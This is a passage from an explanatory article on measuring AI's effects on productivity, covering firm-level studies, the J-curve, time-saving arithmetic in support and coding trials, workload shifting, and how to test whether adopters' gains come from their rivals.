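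| McElheran and colleagues, instrumental variable | About 44% lower TFP for one standard deviation more AI use | Factories that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier | AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 0.29% more sales per employee over three years | Each executive's own idea of what would have happened | Executives can judge this accurately |
| Kharazian and colleagues, high spenders | 10.2% more employees on average over the first two years | High spenders that hadn't yet bought AI | Both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate |
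| Rice and Guerrini, since late 2022 | Revenue per employee grew 1.6 points faster a year | Similar listed firms that never reported using AI | Adopters weren't making other changes at the same time |

These studies measure different outcomes for different kinds of firm, so averaging their estimates would make no sense.

#### AI before and after ChatGPT

Babina and colleagues studied firms that invested in AI during the 2010s, so their results cover the machine learning of that decade and not more recent AI. These firms weren't already growing faster than others before they invested, and their extra growth began two or three years afterward. Both facts make it less likely that growth caused the AI investment.

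The researchers also used an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but affects the outcome only through that adoption. Some firms had long hired from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When those universities began producing more AI graduates, these firms could recruit them more easily. The resulting extra AI hiring also predicted growth. The method would fail if the same graduates helped firms in some other way, but the researchers checked that the universities' overall ranking and general strength in computer science didn't explain the result.

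Employment at the firms rose by 18.1%, almost as much as sales, and the researchers found no change in sales per worker or total factor productivity. The firms had grown without becoming more productive. They had also registered more trademarks and product patents, so their customers may have gained from new products, but we can't tell how much from sales figures.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. According to ITIF, a US think tank on technology policy, when a firm's share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, its total factor productivity grew 7.5 percentage points more over six years and its sales per worker grew 6.2 points more.

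Babina associates hiring AI specialists with roughly one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year between 2018 and 2024, and traces it to jobs that build lasting knowledge into the firm's systems and ways of working. According to ITIF, earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and offshoring don't explain the association. Better management still might, because a well-run firm may both hire AI specialists and improve in other ways.

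#### The 44% loss in factories

McElheran and colleagues' instrumental variable was whether a factory's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Factories whose managers didn't name it used about 8% more AI, which on the researchers' scale is about 0.08 standard deviations. If expertise matters only because it leads to more AI use, then:

Effect of AI = difference in log productivity between the two groups ÷ difference in their AI use

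The estimated effect was −0.587, a loss of about 44%. This estimate comes from dividing a productivity gap of only about 0.047, or a little under 5%, by 0.08. Dividing by such a small number makes the estimate fragile. If one percentage point of the gap had nothing to do with AI, the estimate would move by about 0.12.

Such a gap could arise even if AI had no effect. Managers who have looked seriously into AI are more likely to have noticed that their factories lack the skills for it, and they may also run better factories. The factories that reported a lack of expertise would then be more productive than those that didn't.

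The researchers tested their assumption on workshops that make small custom batches and on firms with a single factory, where reported expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made no clear difference to productivity there either, which supports the assumption, though these are unusual factories. They also stress that the 44% applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. These were about 3% of the sample and tended to have fewer digital records for AI to learn from.

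The 44% figure isn't a sensible estimate for a typical factory. McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each with its own past. In that comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%, a much more plausible figure.

#### What executives think AI did

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The 0.29% average comes from the rest. To calculate it, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

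An executive knows about the new product or the lost client that an outside researcher would miss. But nobody can easily distinguish a 1% effect from ordinary changes in sales, so some firms that reported "no effect" may have had small gains or losses. The results also depend on who answers. The CFO survey described earlier implied a 0.6% gain in revenue per worker from AI in 2025 alone, about twice what these executives reported for three years.

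#### Ramp's high spenders

Kharazian and colleagues' main finding is that firms in the top third for AI spending per employee grew faster after adopting AI than later adopters did, with a headcount gap of about 32% after 18 months. Later adopters are a sensible comparison group, but in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, the two groups' headcounts already differed by more than chance would explain. Among individual sectors, only information, which includes software and media firms, had a statistically significant gain.

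The way they sorted firms may inflate the measured effect. They divided each firm's AI spending in the first three months after adoption by its number of employees just before. A firm that hires quickly in those months will probably buy more AI accounts, which makes it more likely to count as a high spender. The bias is probably small, because high spenders paid about $34 per employee a month and low spenders about $3, so a few extra accounts would reclassify only firms near the cut-off.

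Headcount also doesn't measure productivity or value created, since extra employees are a cost as well as a sign of growth. The paper still advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That advice goes well beyond its evidence. Ramp also has a commercial interest in looking like an authority on what its customers should buy.

Rice and Guerrini found the opposite for jobs. They matched each of 1,296 listed companies that reported using AI with a company in the same sector that had similar size, margins and past growth but never reported using it. Since late 2022, employment at the AI users has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly. Both results could be right, because these companies are much larger than Ramp's high spenders, which averaged 27 employees. But Rice and Guerrini warn that a company may announce its use of AI just as it restructures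 for other reasons. A company that has already decided to cut jobs also has a motive to tell investors about AI.

### Delayed returns and the J-curve

Some of these studies found early losses and others found almost no effect, but neither result proves that AI has no return. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarises an argument by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that measured productivity often falls when firms adopt a major new technology, because they put resources into training and reorganisation, which the statistics don't count as output. Measured productivity rises later, when the training and reorganisation begin to increase output, so a graph of it looks like a J.

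Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. The firm then takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to organise its records for an AI system. Output falls to $9 million, and measured labour productivity falls by 10%. But if the organised records are worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before once they are counted.

The following year, the ten return to their old jobs, and with the new system the firm produces $10.5 million. Measured productivity is 5% higher than at the start. This overstates what the firm has gained, because part of the extra $500,000 is the return on the $1 million it invested. Early measurements therefore understate the gain, and later ones can overstate it.

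McElheran and colleagues found signs that the early losses in factories were real disruption, not just uncounted investment. Factories that used more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforces. Factories at least 25 years old also dropped established practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees, and the researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of those factories' productivity loss. These findings rest on the same fragile instrumental variable, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

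There is some evidence of a recovery too. Manufacturers that used AI in 2017 grew faster than others over the next four years in sales, employment and labour productivity. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, in a period when employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. But the comparison covers only firms that survived until 2021, so it leaves out any that failed partly because of AI.

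People can use the J-curve argument to excuse any disappointing result unless they say when the recovery is due. In the first year, a firm that wastes $1 million on reorganisation loses as much output as one that invests it well, so a delayed return looks the same as no return.

To tell whether the returns to AI are merely delayed, researchers could group firms by the year they adopted it and follow every firm, including those that close or stop using AI. If returns are delayed, each group should improve a similar length of time after adoption. If all the groups improve in the same calendar year, better AI models or a stronger economy are more likely causes. Rice and Guerrini found that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at similar firms, and that since then it has grown faster. They think this may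 be the start of the upward part of the J-curve. But their results don't settle the question, because the later period includes both early adopters that have had years to adjust and new adopters with better AI, and the gain is only marginally significant.

Spending on retraining and reorganisation should fall once a firm has adjusted to AI. If it never falls, it is a running cost and not an investment. Gains should also be larger at firms that retrained and reorganised than at firms that only bought AI subscriptions, although firms that choose to retrain their staff may have been better managed in the first place.

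Executives' forecasts can also be tested against later results. Those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, after reporting a gain of around 0.3% over the last three. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If executives are still reporting gains of around 0.3% in early 2029, the claim that the returns are only delayed will be much harder to defend.

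### Randomising AI across firms

An experiment can deal with selection by offering AI, or training in how to use it, to a random group of firms. Strong firms, firms about to expand and firms buying new machinery are then no more likely than others to get the offer. Researchers still need to follow every firm, including those that close and those that ignore the offer. Suppose the offer raises sales by 2% on average among the firms that get it, but only 40% of them use AI because of it. The average effect on those users is 2% ÷ 0.4, or 5%, provided the offer had no effect on the rest.

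McElheran and colleagues caution that giving AI to random firms might not produce a realistic estimate, because the gains depend on how firms reorganise around it. A firm that receives AI by lottery may put less effort into reorganising than one that chose to buy it. One solution is to randomise help with reorganisation as well, so that some firms get AI, some get help, some get both and some get neither. This would also show whether the two are worth more together, as they were in the warehouse.

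Even a well-run experiment of this kind can make captured value look like created value. Suppose 100 of a city's 200 bakeries, chosen at random, get an AI marketing tool. Their average monthly sales rise from $10,000 to $10,300, while average sales at the other 100 fall from $10,000 to $9,800 because some of their customers have switched. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of $500 per bakery with the tool, but $200 of that is the other bakeries' loss. The tool raised its users' sales by only $300, and $200 of that came from their rivals, so total sales rose by just $100 for each bakery that got it. This is interference again, which random assignment doesn't remove. To detect it, researchers would have to vary the share of bakeries with the tool from one city to another.

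## Following saved time from a task to finished output

Many experiments avoid the problem of comparing different firms by giving AI to some workers within one firm, or by allowing it on some tasks but not others. These experiments can show how much faster people work with AI. But speeding up a task leads to more finished output only if the task takes up a substantial share of the job, people use the saved time productively, later steps can keep up, and somebody wants the extra output.

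### The arithmetic of saved time

The time AI saves across a whole job depends on how much it saves on a task and how much of the job that task takes up:

Share of working time saved = task's share of the job × share of the task's time saved

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company settles 50 claims in a 40-hour week and spends 12 of those hours, or 30%, writing letters. AI cuts the time for each letter by 40%. The clerk then saves 30% × 40% = 12% of the week, or 4.8 hours. If the clerk uses those hours to settle more claims in the same way, output rises by:

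1 ÷ (1 − 0.12) − 1 = 13.6%

That is about 57 claims instead of 50. Even an AI that wrote letters instantly would save only 12 hours, so the clerk could settle at most 71 claims.

Studies often report a gain in speed, which is a different percentage from the saving in time. Someone who works 100% faster saves 50% of the time. In general:

Share of time saved = gain in speed ÷ (1 + gain in speed)

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined more than 1,000 estimates from studies of generative AI at work. On average, AI raised productivity on a task by about 17%, or by 7.4% under one correction for researchers' tendency to publish positive results. If the 17% came entirely from working faster, AI would save 14.5% of the time spent on the task. For a task that takes up 30% of a job, that is 4.4% of working time. The studies date from before mid-2025, so newer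 tools may save much more time on a task, but the saving across the whole job still depends on the task's share of it.

The clerk's gain can shrink further. If the clerk spends half the freed time on longer breaks, the clerk is better off but settles only about 53 claims. If a manager has to approve every claim and can approve only 52 a week, the rest pile up waiting for approval. AI also doesn't increase the number of claims customers make. If they make only 50 a week, the clerk settles 50, and the benefit is the 4.8 free hours.

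#### Tasks that people do only because AI makes them cheap

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer switches to writing four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so the gain measured on those tasks is 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on those tasks is 50%.

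The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. In METR's example, value equals the square root of the product of documents and code changes, and the gain is 41%. The range widens when AI saves more time. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the range runs from 67% to 200%, and the gain in value is 124%.

The highest of these figures come from people estimating how long their current work would have taken without AI. For example, an analyst might use AI to build in one hour a dashboard that would otherwise have taken ten. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the analyst's time, nobody would have built it without AI, and the gain is one hour rather than the estimated nine.

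METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

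### Customer support with a fixed number of problems

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. The company gave them an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company didn't choose the order at random, so the researchers had to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

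Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

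Customers would have had these problems with or without AI, so resolving 15% more issues per hour doesn't mean resolving 15% more issues in total. Suppose the company gets 10,000 contacts a month and each agent resolves two an hour, which takes 5,000 hours of work. At 2.3 an hour, the same contacts take 4,348 hours, which saves 652 hours, or 13%.

The value of those hours depends on what happens to them. If customers used to give up because the queue was too long, agents can now help them, and the company produces more. If the company cuts the hours and the agents find other jobs, the gain is whatever they produce there. At $20 an hour, that might be about $13,000 a month. If the agents instead wait longer between chats, nobody produces anything extra, although the agents may enjoy a calmer shift. The study doesn't show which happened, because the researchers couldn't observe wages or how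 many agents the company needed.

Customers can gain even if the saved hours go to waste. If each of the 10,000 customers gets an answer three minutes sooner and values an hour at $15, they gain $7,500 a month, none of which appears in the company's accounts. When an agent fixes a problem properly the first time, the customer also doesn't have to come back. Handling more chats at once could have made agents slower to reply, but customers wrote in a friendlier tone and asked for a supervisor less often, so the service probably didn't get worse.

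Agents who share a queue can affect each other's figures. Suppose only 20 issues come in and two agents would normally resolve ten each. One gets AI and resolves 11.5, which leaves 8.5 for the other. Comparing the two agents gives a gain of 35%, but the team still resolved 20 issues. This happens only when agents run out of customers and the study counts their waiting time as working time, so it is more likely in a quiet support centre than in a busy one.

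Some effects appear only later. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it, so they seem to have learned from it. In a less encouraging experiment by Shen and Tamkin, summarised by Imas, 52 software engineers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner and then scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also point out that if the best agents increasingly follow the assistant's suggestions, future versions of it will have fewer original answers to learn from.

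*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that weaker agents relied more on AI. The weakest fifth of agents followed its suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth.

Breast cancer screening is another job with a fixed workload, and researchers have measured results that matter to patients. Imas describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 93 to 82, which is a good sign, although a difference that small could be chance. The trial's gains include earlier detection as well as radiologists' time, and earlier detection surely matters more to the women whose cancers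 were found earlier.

### What Danish workers did with the time

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, teaching and office work.

The time savings were small on average. According to Tech Policy Press, the first version of the study, from April 2025, put the average at 2.8% of working hours, which is 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. But in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving over an hour a day.

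Most of the saved time seems to have gone back into work. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they had used the time for other tasks, and about 30% said they had spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% said they had taken more breaks or leisure. But these answers don't show whether the additional work was as valuable as the work people were already doing.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared chatbot users' pay with that of similar non-users. Users earned 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out. After accounting for that earlier gap, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The first version of the paper, then called *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out average effects larger than 1%, as FlowingData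 (2025) reported. The latest revision, from March 2026, reaches the same conclusion with less precision, ruling out average effects larger than 2%.

Chatbots may still have affected output. If workers saved 2.8% of their time and half of that went into higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1.4%, an effect too small for the revised study to rule out. The results for heavy users are more informative. Even people who said they saved over an hour a day had no detectable rise in pay. Either they overestimated their savings, or the benefit went to employers, to customers or into an easier working day. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its data on firms' finances end in 2022.

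Chatbots also created new tasks for about 17% of users in workplaces that promoted AI and about 8% in workplaces that didn't. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output and dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace. The work of fitting AI in may fade once the systems are running, but the checking will probably last as long as people use AI and can't fully trust it.

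Some of the new work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. It affected 4% of all non-users but 10% of the teachers among them, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. Comparing the output of teachers who use AI with that of teachers who don't could therefore make this burden look like a benefit of AI. If the non-users get less teaching done because they are checking essays for AI, the users will look more productive.

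### From faster coding to more software

Software companies keep detailed records of their developers' work, so researchers can follow it through several stages. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The trials, run in 2022 and 2023, tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as developers typed.

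The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging them into the main code. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. They also compiled their code (turned it into a program that a computer can run) 38% more often.

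The individual trials were less clear. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests. Most of them weren't using it yet, and scaling up the result to account for this gave 22%, but neither figure was statistically different from zero. In an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with an even wider margin of error.

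Activity sometimes rose more than the amount of working code. In the main Accenture trial, being offered Copilot increased the number of compilations by 56%, but the share that succeeded fell by about 10%. Together, these figures suggest that successful compilations rose by roughly 41%. Developers may have been compiling code to test the AI's suggestions, which is a reasonable way to write software, but each attempt shouldn't be counted as output.

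METR's 2025 randomised trial measured how long 16 experienced developers took on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither figure was statistically significant, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made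 it hard to measure how long a task took.

#### The wait for review

Faster coding can lengthen the queue for review without increasing finished output. Suppose a team has eight people who each write five code changes a week and two who each review 20, so it finishes 40 a week. With AI, each writer produces 7.5 changes a week. The team now writes 60 but still finishes 40, and the queue grows by 20 every week. If one writer switches to reviewing, the other seven write 52.5 changes and the three reviewers can handle them all. The team then finishes 31% more than it did before AI, while each remaining writer produces 50% more.

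There are signs of this problem in practice. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. It also cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Across 22,000 developers, the median time a pull request spent in review was 441.5% higher in the period when each organisation used AI most than in the period when it used AI least, and the number merged without any review was 31.3% higher.

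Faros's comparison doesn't prove that AI caused either change, since other things may have changed at the same companies. Review time can also be mostly waiting, so reviewers aren't necessarily doing five times as much work. But code changes that wait longer reach users later, and those that skip review may need fixing afterwards. A company that wants more from faster coding may therefore need to spend its next dollar on review and testing, including AI tools for that work.

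### Counts that rise without more usable output

People can produce more output without getting more done. A developer can split one feature into three pull requests, a support agent can close a ticket that the customer has to reopen the next day, and an office worker can write a ten-page report when two pages would have been enough. AI makes all of these easier, and the longer report also takes colleagues more time to read.

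*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier Faros data in which teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks but merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. Taken at face value, these figures imply about five times as much changed code. The tasks may have become bigger, or the AI may have written longer code for the same result. Someone could report a gain of 21%, 98% or 400% from the same teams, depending on whether they counted tasks, pull requests or changed code.

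The number of bugs rose by 9%, but the teams completed 21% more tasks, so there were fewer known bugs per task than before. The time the teams later spent repairing the new code would be a better test of quality, because bugs can take months to discover.

Pull request counts can also fall while output rises. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes a tool from the software company Zed that lets developers review and merge an AI agent's changes without opening a pull request. A team that switched to it would show no output in a count of pull requests.

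Measuring both the number and the quality of finished products avoids some of these problems. In a study of books summarised by Imas, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Quality rose among the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category, but not among the top 100. They estimate that readers' consumer surplus could eventually rise by 25% to 50%, which would be a large benefit but far smaller than the 200% increase in new titles. For software, the equivalent would be to count the features people use and estimate what they are worth to those users.

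### When the work moves to someone else

An AI user's figures can improve because a colleague's get worse. Suppose a help desk receives 48 easy problems a day, which take ten minutes each, and 16 hard ones, which take 30. Two agents share them equally, so each resolves 32 in eight hours. One of them then gets a useless AI tool, but the manager assumes it suits simple questions and sends that agent all the easy ones. The agent with AI now resolves 48 problems a day and the other only 16. The AI user looks three times as productive as the other agent, but the team still resolves 64 problems a day.

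Sorting work this way can be sensible if AI is better at the easy cases. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports earlier research in which coding agents did better on relatively simple, low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation. Giving them those changes frees people for harder ones. But the agents' success rate on easy work doesn't show how they would do on harder work, and the people left with the hard work will seem to have slowed down. Researchers can check for this sorting by comparing the cases each group handles. In the Alibaba experiment, the mix of customer issues differed by no more than about two percentage points between weaker and stronger agents, so easier cases probably don't explain much of the difference between them.

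AI can also shift checking and correction from one person to another. Suppose someone uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of three, but leaves out the reasoning, and three colleagues each spend an hour working out what it means. The writer has saved two hours, but the team has lost one overall. People call work that looks finished but doesn't help anyone get the job done "workslop." Platformer cites a finding that about 40% of it comes from colleagues at the same level and at least 16% from those above, whose work employees may find especially hard to send back.

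The trials in Cui and colleagues' study could have had a similar problem, because a developer who submits more pull requests gives colleagues more to review. If those colleagues are in the control group, they have less time to write code, which raises the measured effect of AI. Microsoft assigned about two thirds of the developers in its trial by team, which would have kept much of the reviewing within the same group. Accenture assigned each developer separately.

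To find out whether a team has gained anything, its manager needs figures for everyone involved, including people who don't use AI:

| What may be happening | What improves for the AI user | What to measure for the team |
|---|---|---|
| AI users get the easier cases | Cases closed per hour | Cases closed per hour by everyone, at each level of difficulty |
| Colleagues check and correct the work | Drafts or code changes produced | Total hours per accepted piece of work, including review and correction |
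| Problems come back | Tickets closed | Customers who return with the same problem, and time spent on repairs |
| Work piles up at a later step | Work started or submitted | Time from request to delivery, and the number of items waiting |
| People split work into smaller pieces | Tickets or pull requests completed | Finished jobs or features of similar size |
| Nobody needs the extra work | Documents or dashboards produced | How many people use them, and what they would give up to keep them |

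## Testing whether a firm's gain is its rivals' loss

Even when a whole team finishes more work, its firm may be selling the extra output to people who would otherwise have bought from a rival. To find out, researchers also have to measure what happened to the firm's rivals.

### When winning customers wastes resources and when it saves them

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) explains why a new business can be worth more to its owner than to society as a whole. Setting up the business costs money, and if existing firms sell less once it opens, part of its profit is profit they have lost.

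Suppose three driving schools in a town give 900 lessons a month at $50 each, and each lesson costs $30 in wages and fuel. A fourth school opens and pays $4,000 a month for its premises and cars. It gives 230 lessons, but 210 of them would otherwise have taken place at the older schools. The new school earns $20 on each lesson, or $4,600, leaving a profit of $600. The older schools lose 210 × $20 = $4,200. If learners value the 20 additional lessons at $55 each, they gain $100. The town is $3,500 a month worse off overall, because it is paying for a fourth set of premises and cars to give almost the same number of lessons.

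Variety can reverse this result. Suppose the new school specialises in nervous drivers, and the learners who switched value each of their 210 lessons there at $20 more than a lesson at their old school. That adds $4,200, so the town is now $700 better off. The school's profit is still $600, because it charges the same price as before.

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how total listening changes with the number of stations. If a new station barely raises the total, most of its audience must have come from other stations. The paper also points out that lower prices can offset the waste from this kind of entry.

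The same reasoning applies to an existing firm that pays for AI. A driving school that spends $4,000 a month on AI marketing and wins 210 lessons from its rivals has made the same kind of investment as the fourth school.

Taking customers from rivals can also make an industry more efficient. Suppose one factory makes ten chairs a day per worker and another makes five. Each has ten workers, so together they make 150 chairs a day, or 7.5 per worker. If the more efficient factory wins orders for 30 chairs a day from the other, it needs 13 workers to make 130 chairs, and the other needs four to make 20. The industry still makes 150 chairs, but with 17 workers instead of 20, so output per worker rises to 8.8. This frees three people to do something else, even though neither factory has improved and every extra sale came from a rival.

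But if the less efficient factory wins those 30 orders, perhaps because it has better AI marketing, the industry needs 23 workers to make the same 150 chairs, and its output per worker falls to 6.5. In both cases, the winner's sales rise by 30 chairs, so its sales figures alone don't show whether the industry has become more efficient.

### The rival-exposure test

To look for business stealing, researchers estimate an equation that includes the firm's own adoption and its rivals' adoption:

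Change in a firm's sales = a + b × own adoption + c × rivals' adoption + other factors

Here, b is the effect of adopting the technology, and c is the effect of going from no adoption among rivals to complete adoption. A negative c suggests that adopters take sales from their competitors. Leaving out rivals' adoption inflates b, just as comparing the two groups of bakeries inflated the marketing tool's effect.

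A firm's exposure to rivals' AI adoption depends on what it sells. For example, if a furniture maker gets 60% of its sales from desks and 40% from beds, and rivals that use AI have 30% of the desk market and 10% of the bed market, its exposure is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If there are many small adopters, the effect on the whole industry is roughly:

Change in industry sales = adopters' share of the industry × (b + c)

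Suppose adopters make 20% of the industry's sales and b is 10%. If c is −10%, the rivals' losses cancel out the adopters' gains. If c is −4%, the losses cancel 40% of the gains, and industry sales rise by 1.2%. Researchers can then check this estimate against actual totals by testing whether industries with more adoption grew faster than similar industries with less.

#### What distorts the result

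A change in demand can hide business stealing. If more people start working from home, every desk maker may sell more and have more money to spend on AI. Suppose rivals' AI takes 4% of a firm's sales while the boom adds 5%. The firm's sales rise by 1%, and the researcher may conclude that its rivals' AI did no harm. If firms instead adopt AI because demand is falling, the researcher may blame rivals' AI for sales that the firm lost to the fall in demand. Strong firms also tend to adopt AI first, and they might have taken customers from their rivals even without it.

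Firms can also learn from each other. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers moving among more than 16,000 US companies. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI, especially firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation. A firm that hires such workers from a competitor may therefore become more productive because of the competitor's AI, but also lose customers because of it. The coefficient c would combine the two effects, and could be zero even if both were large.

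Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects in a study of research spending by US companies. They measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the fields of their patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries they sold in. These measures can differ, since makers of hearing aids and headphones may use similar technology without competing for customers, and two furniture makers may compete without holding patents in the same fields.

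For each firm, the researchers calculated two weighted totals of other firms' research spending. One gave more weight to firms with similar technology, and the other to firms selling in the same markets. Firms gained from research by technologically similar firms and lost from research by competitors. The gains were larger than the losses, and the researchers estimated that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research. A study of AI could use hiring links instead of patents to measure technological similarity, as long as enough firms learn from each other without competing, or compete without learning from each other.

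### Robots in French factories

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) applies the rival-exposure test to 55,390 French manufacturers, using data from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots in those years, but they were mostly large firms and employed 20% of manufacturing workers.

Value added rose by about 20% more at firms that bought robots than at other firms in the same industry, and hours of work rose by 10.9% more. When larger firms were given more weight, the differences were 9.4% and 5.4%. Someone who looked only at these firms might conclude that robots create jobs.

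The robot users' competitors, however, shrank. When robot users' share of a firm's market was 10 percentage points higher, that firm's hours of work fell by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%. Once the researchers took this into account, the robot users' gain in hours fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, which isn't clearly different from zero. Across manufacturing, the robot users' growth added 0.7% to hours of work, but their competition removed 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%.

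That total measures work, not output, and making the same goods with 3.2% less labour would be a saving if the workers found other jobs. The evidence on output is much weaker, because the 2.1% fall in competitors' value added could be due to chance. Applying the same weights to the value-added estimates gives a net fall of about 1.7%, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial rise.

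Sales appear to have moved to more efficient producers. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the adopters' gains in value added to higher physical productivity rather than higher prices. Exporters that bought robots lowered their prices, so some of the benefit went to customers. Falling prices would also make the industry look worse when measured by value added in money than by the quantity of goods it produced.

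The estimates have other weaknesses. To measure the effect on competitors, the researchers compared firms that shared a main industry but sold different amounts in other industries. If the industries that bought many robots were declining for other reasons, firms that also sold there would have shrunk anyway. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created elsewhere. But industries that adopted more robots did tend to lose employment, which fits the main result, and Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found a similar pattern among competitors in Spain.

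### How much of this evidence exists for AI

Few studies apply this test to firms using AI. The firm-level estimates described earlier compare adopters with other firms, but that comparison doesn't by itself show how much of the adopters' gain came from those other firms.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) sets out a method for Canadian business records. One of its hypotheses is that part of the gain at firms more exposed to AI comes from less exposed rivals, so the gain for the industry is smaller. But Agyekum has so far tested the method only on 20,000 simulated firms with a known AI effect built in. The results show how accurately the method recovers that effect, but they are not evidence about real firms. The main comparison is between more and less exposed firms in the same industry, so it would count the rivals' losses as part of AI's benefit unless researchers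 also checked industry totals.

### Markets where AI-made goods compete with human-made ones

More evidence comes from markets where people sell or share things made with AI. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines a large stock image website. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a site where artists post pictures in the style of Japanese comics and animation. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cover ebooks on Amazon.

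| Market | Human sellers | Buyers or viewers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | About a third fewer sales of new images | More variety and slightly higher quality | 13% to 48% more new images sold |
| Pictures on Pixiv | 10% fewer uploads and about 30% fewer bookmarks per post | No estimate | No estimate |
| Ebooks on Amazon | More books from established authors, but less revenue per book in most fiction genres | 7.2% more consumer surplus from new books in 2025 | No reliable estimate |

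Business stealing is especially costly to sellers in these markets. An extra copy of a picture or an ebook costs almost nothing to supply, so losing a sale saves them almost nothing. Any savings from AI would come from reducing the time it takes to make the original.

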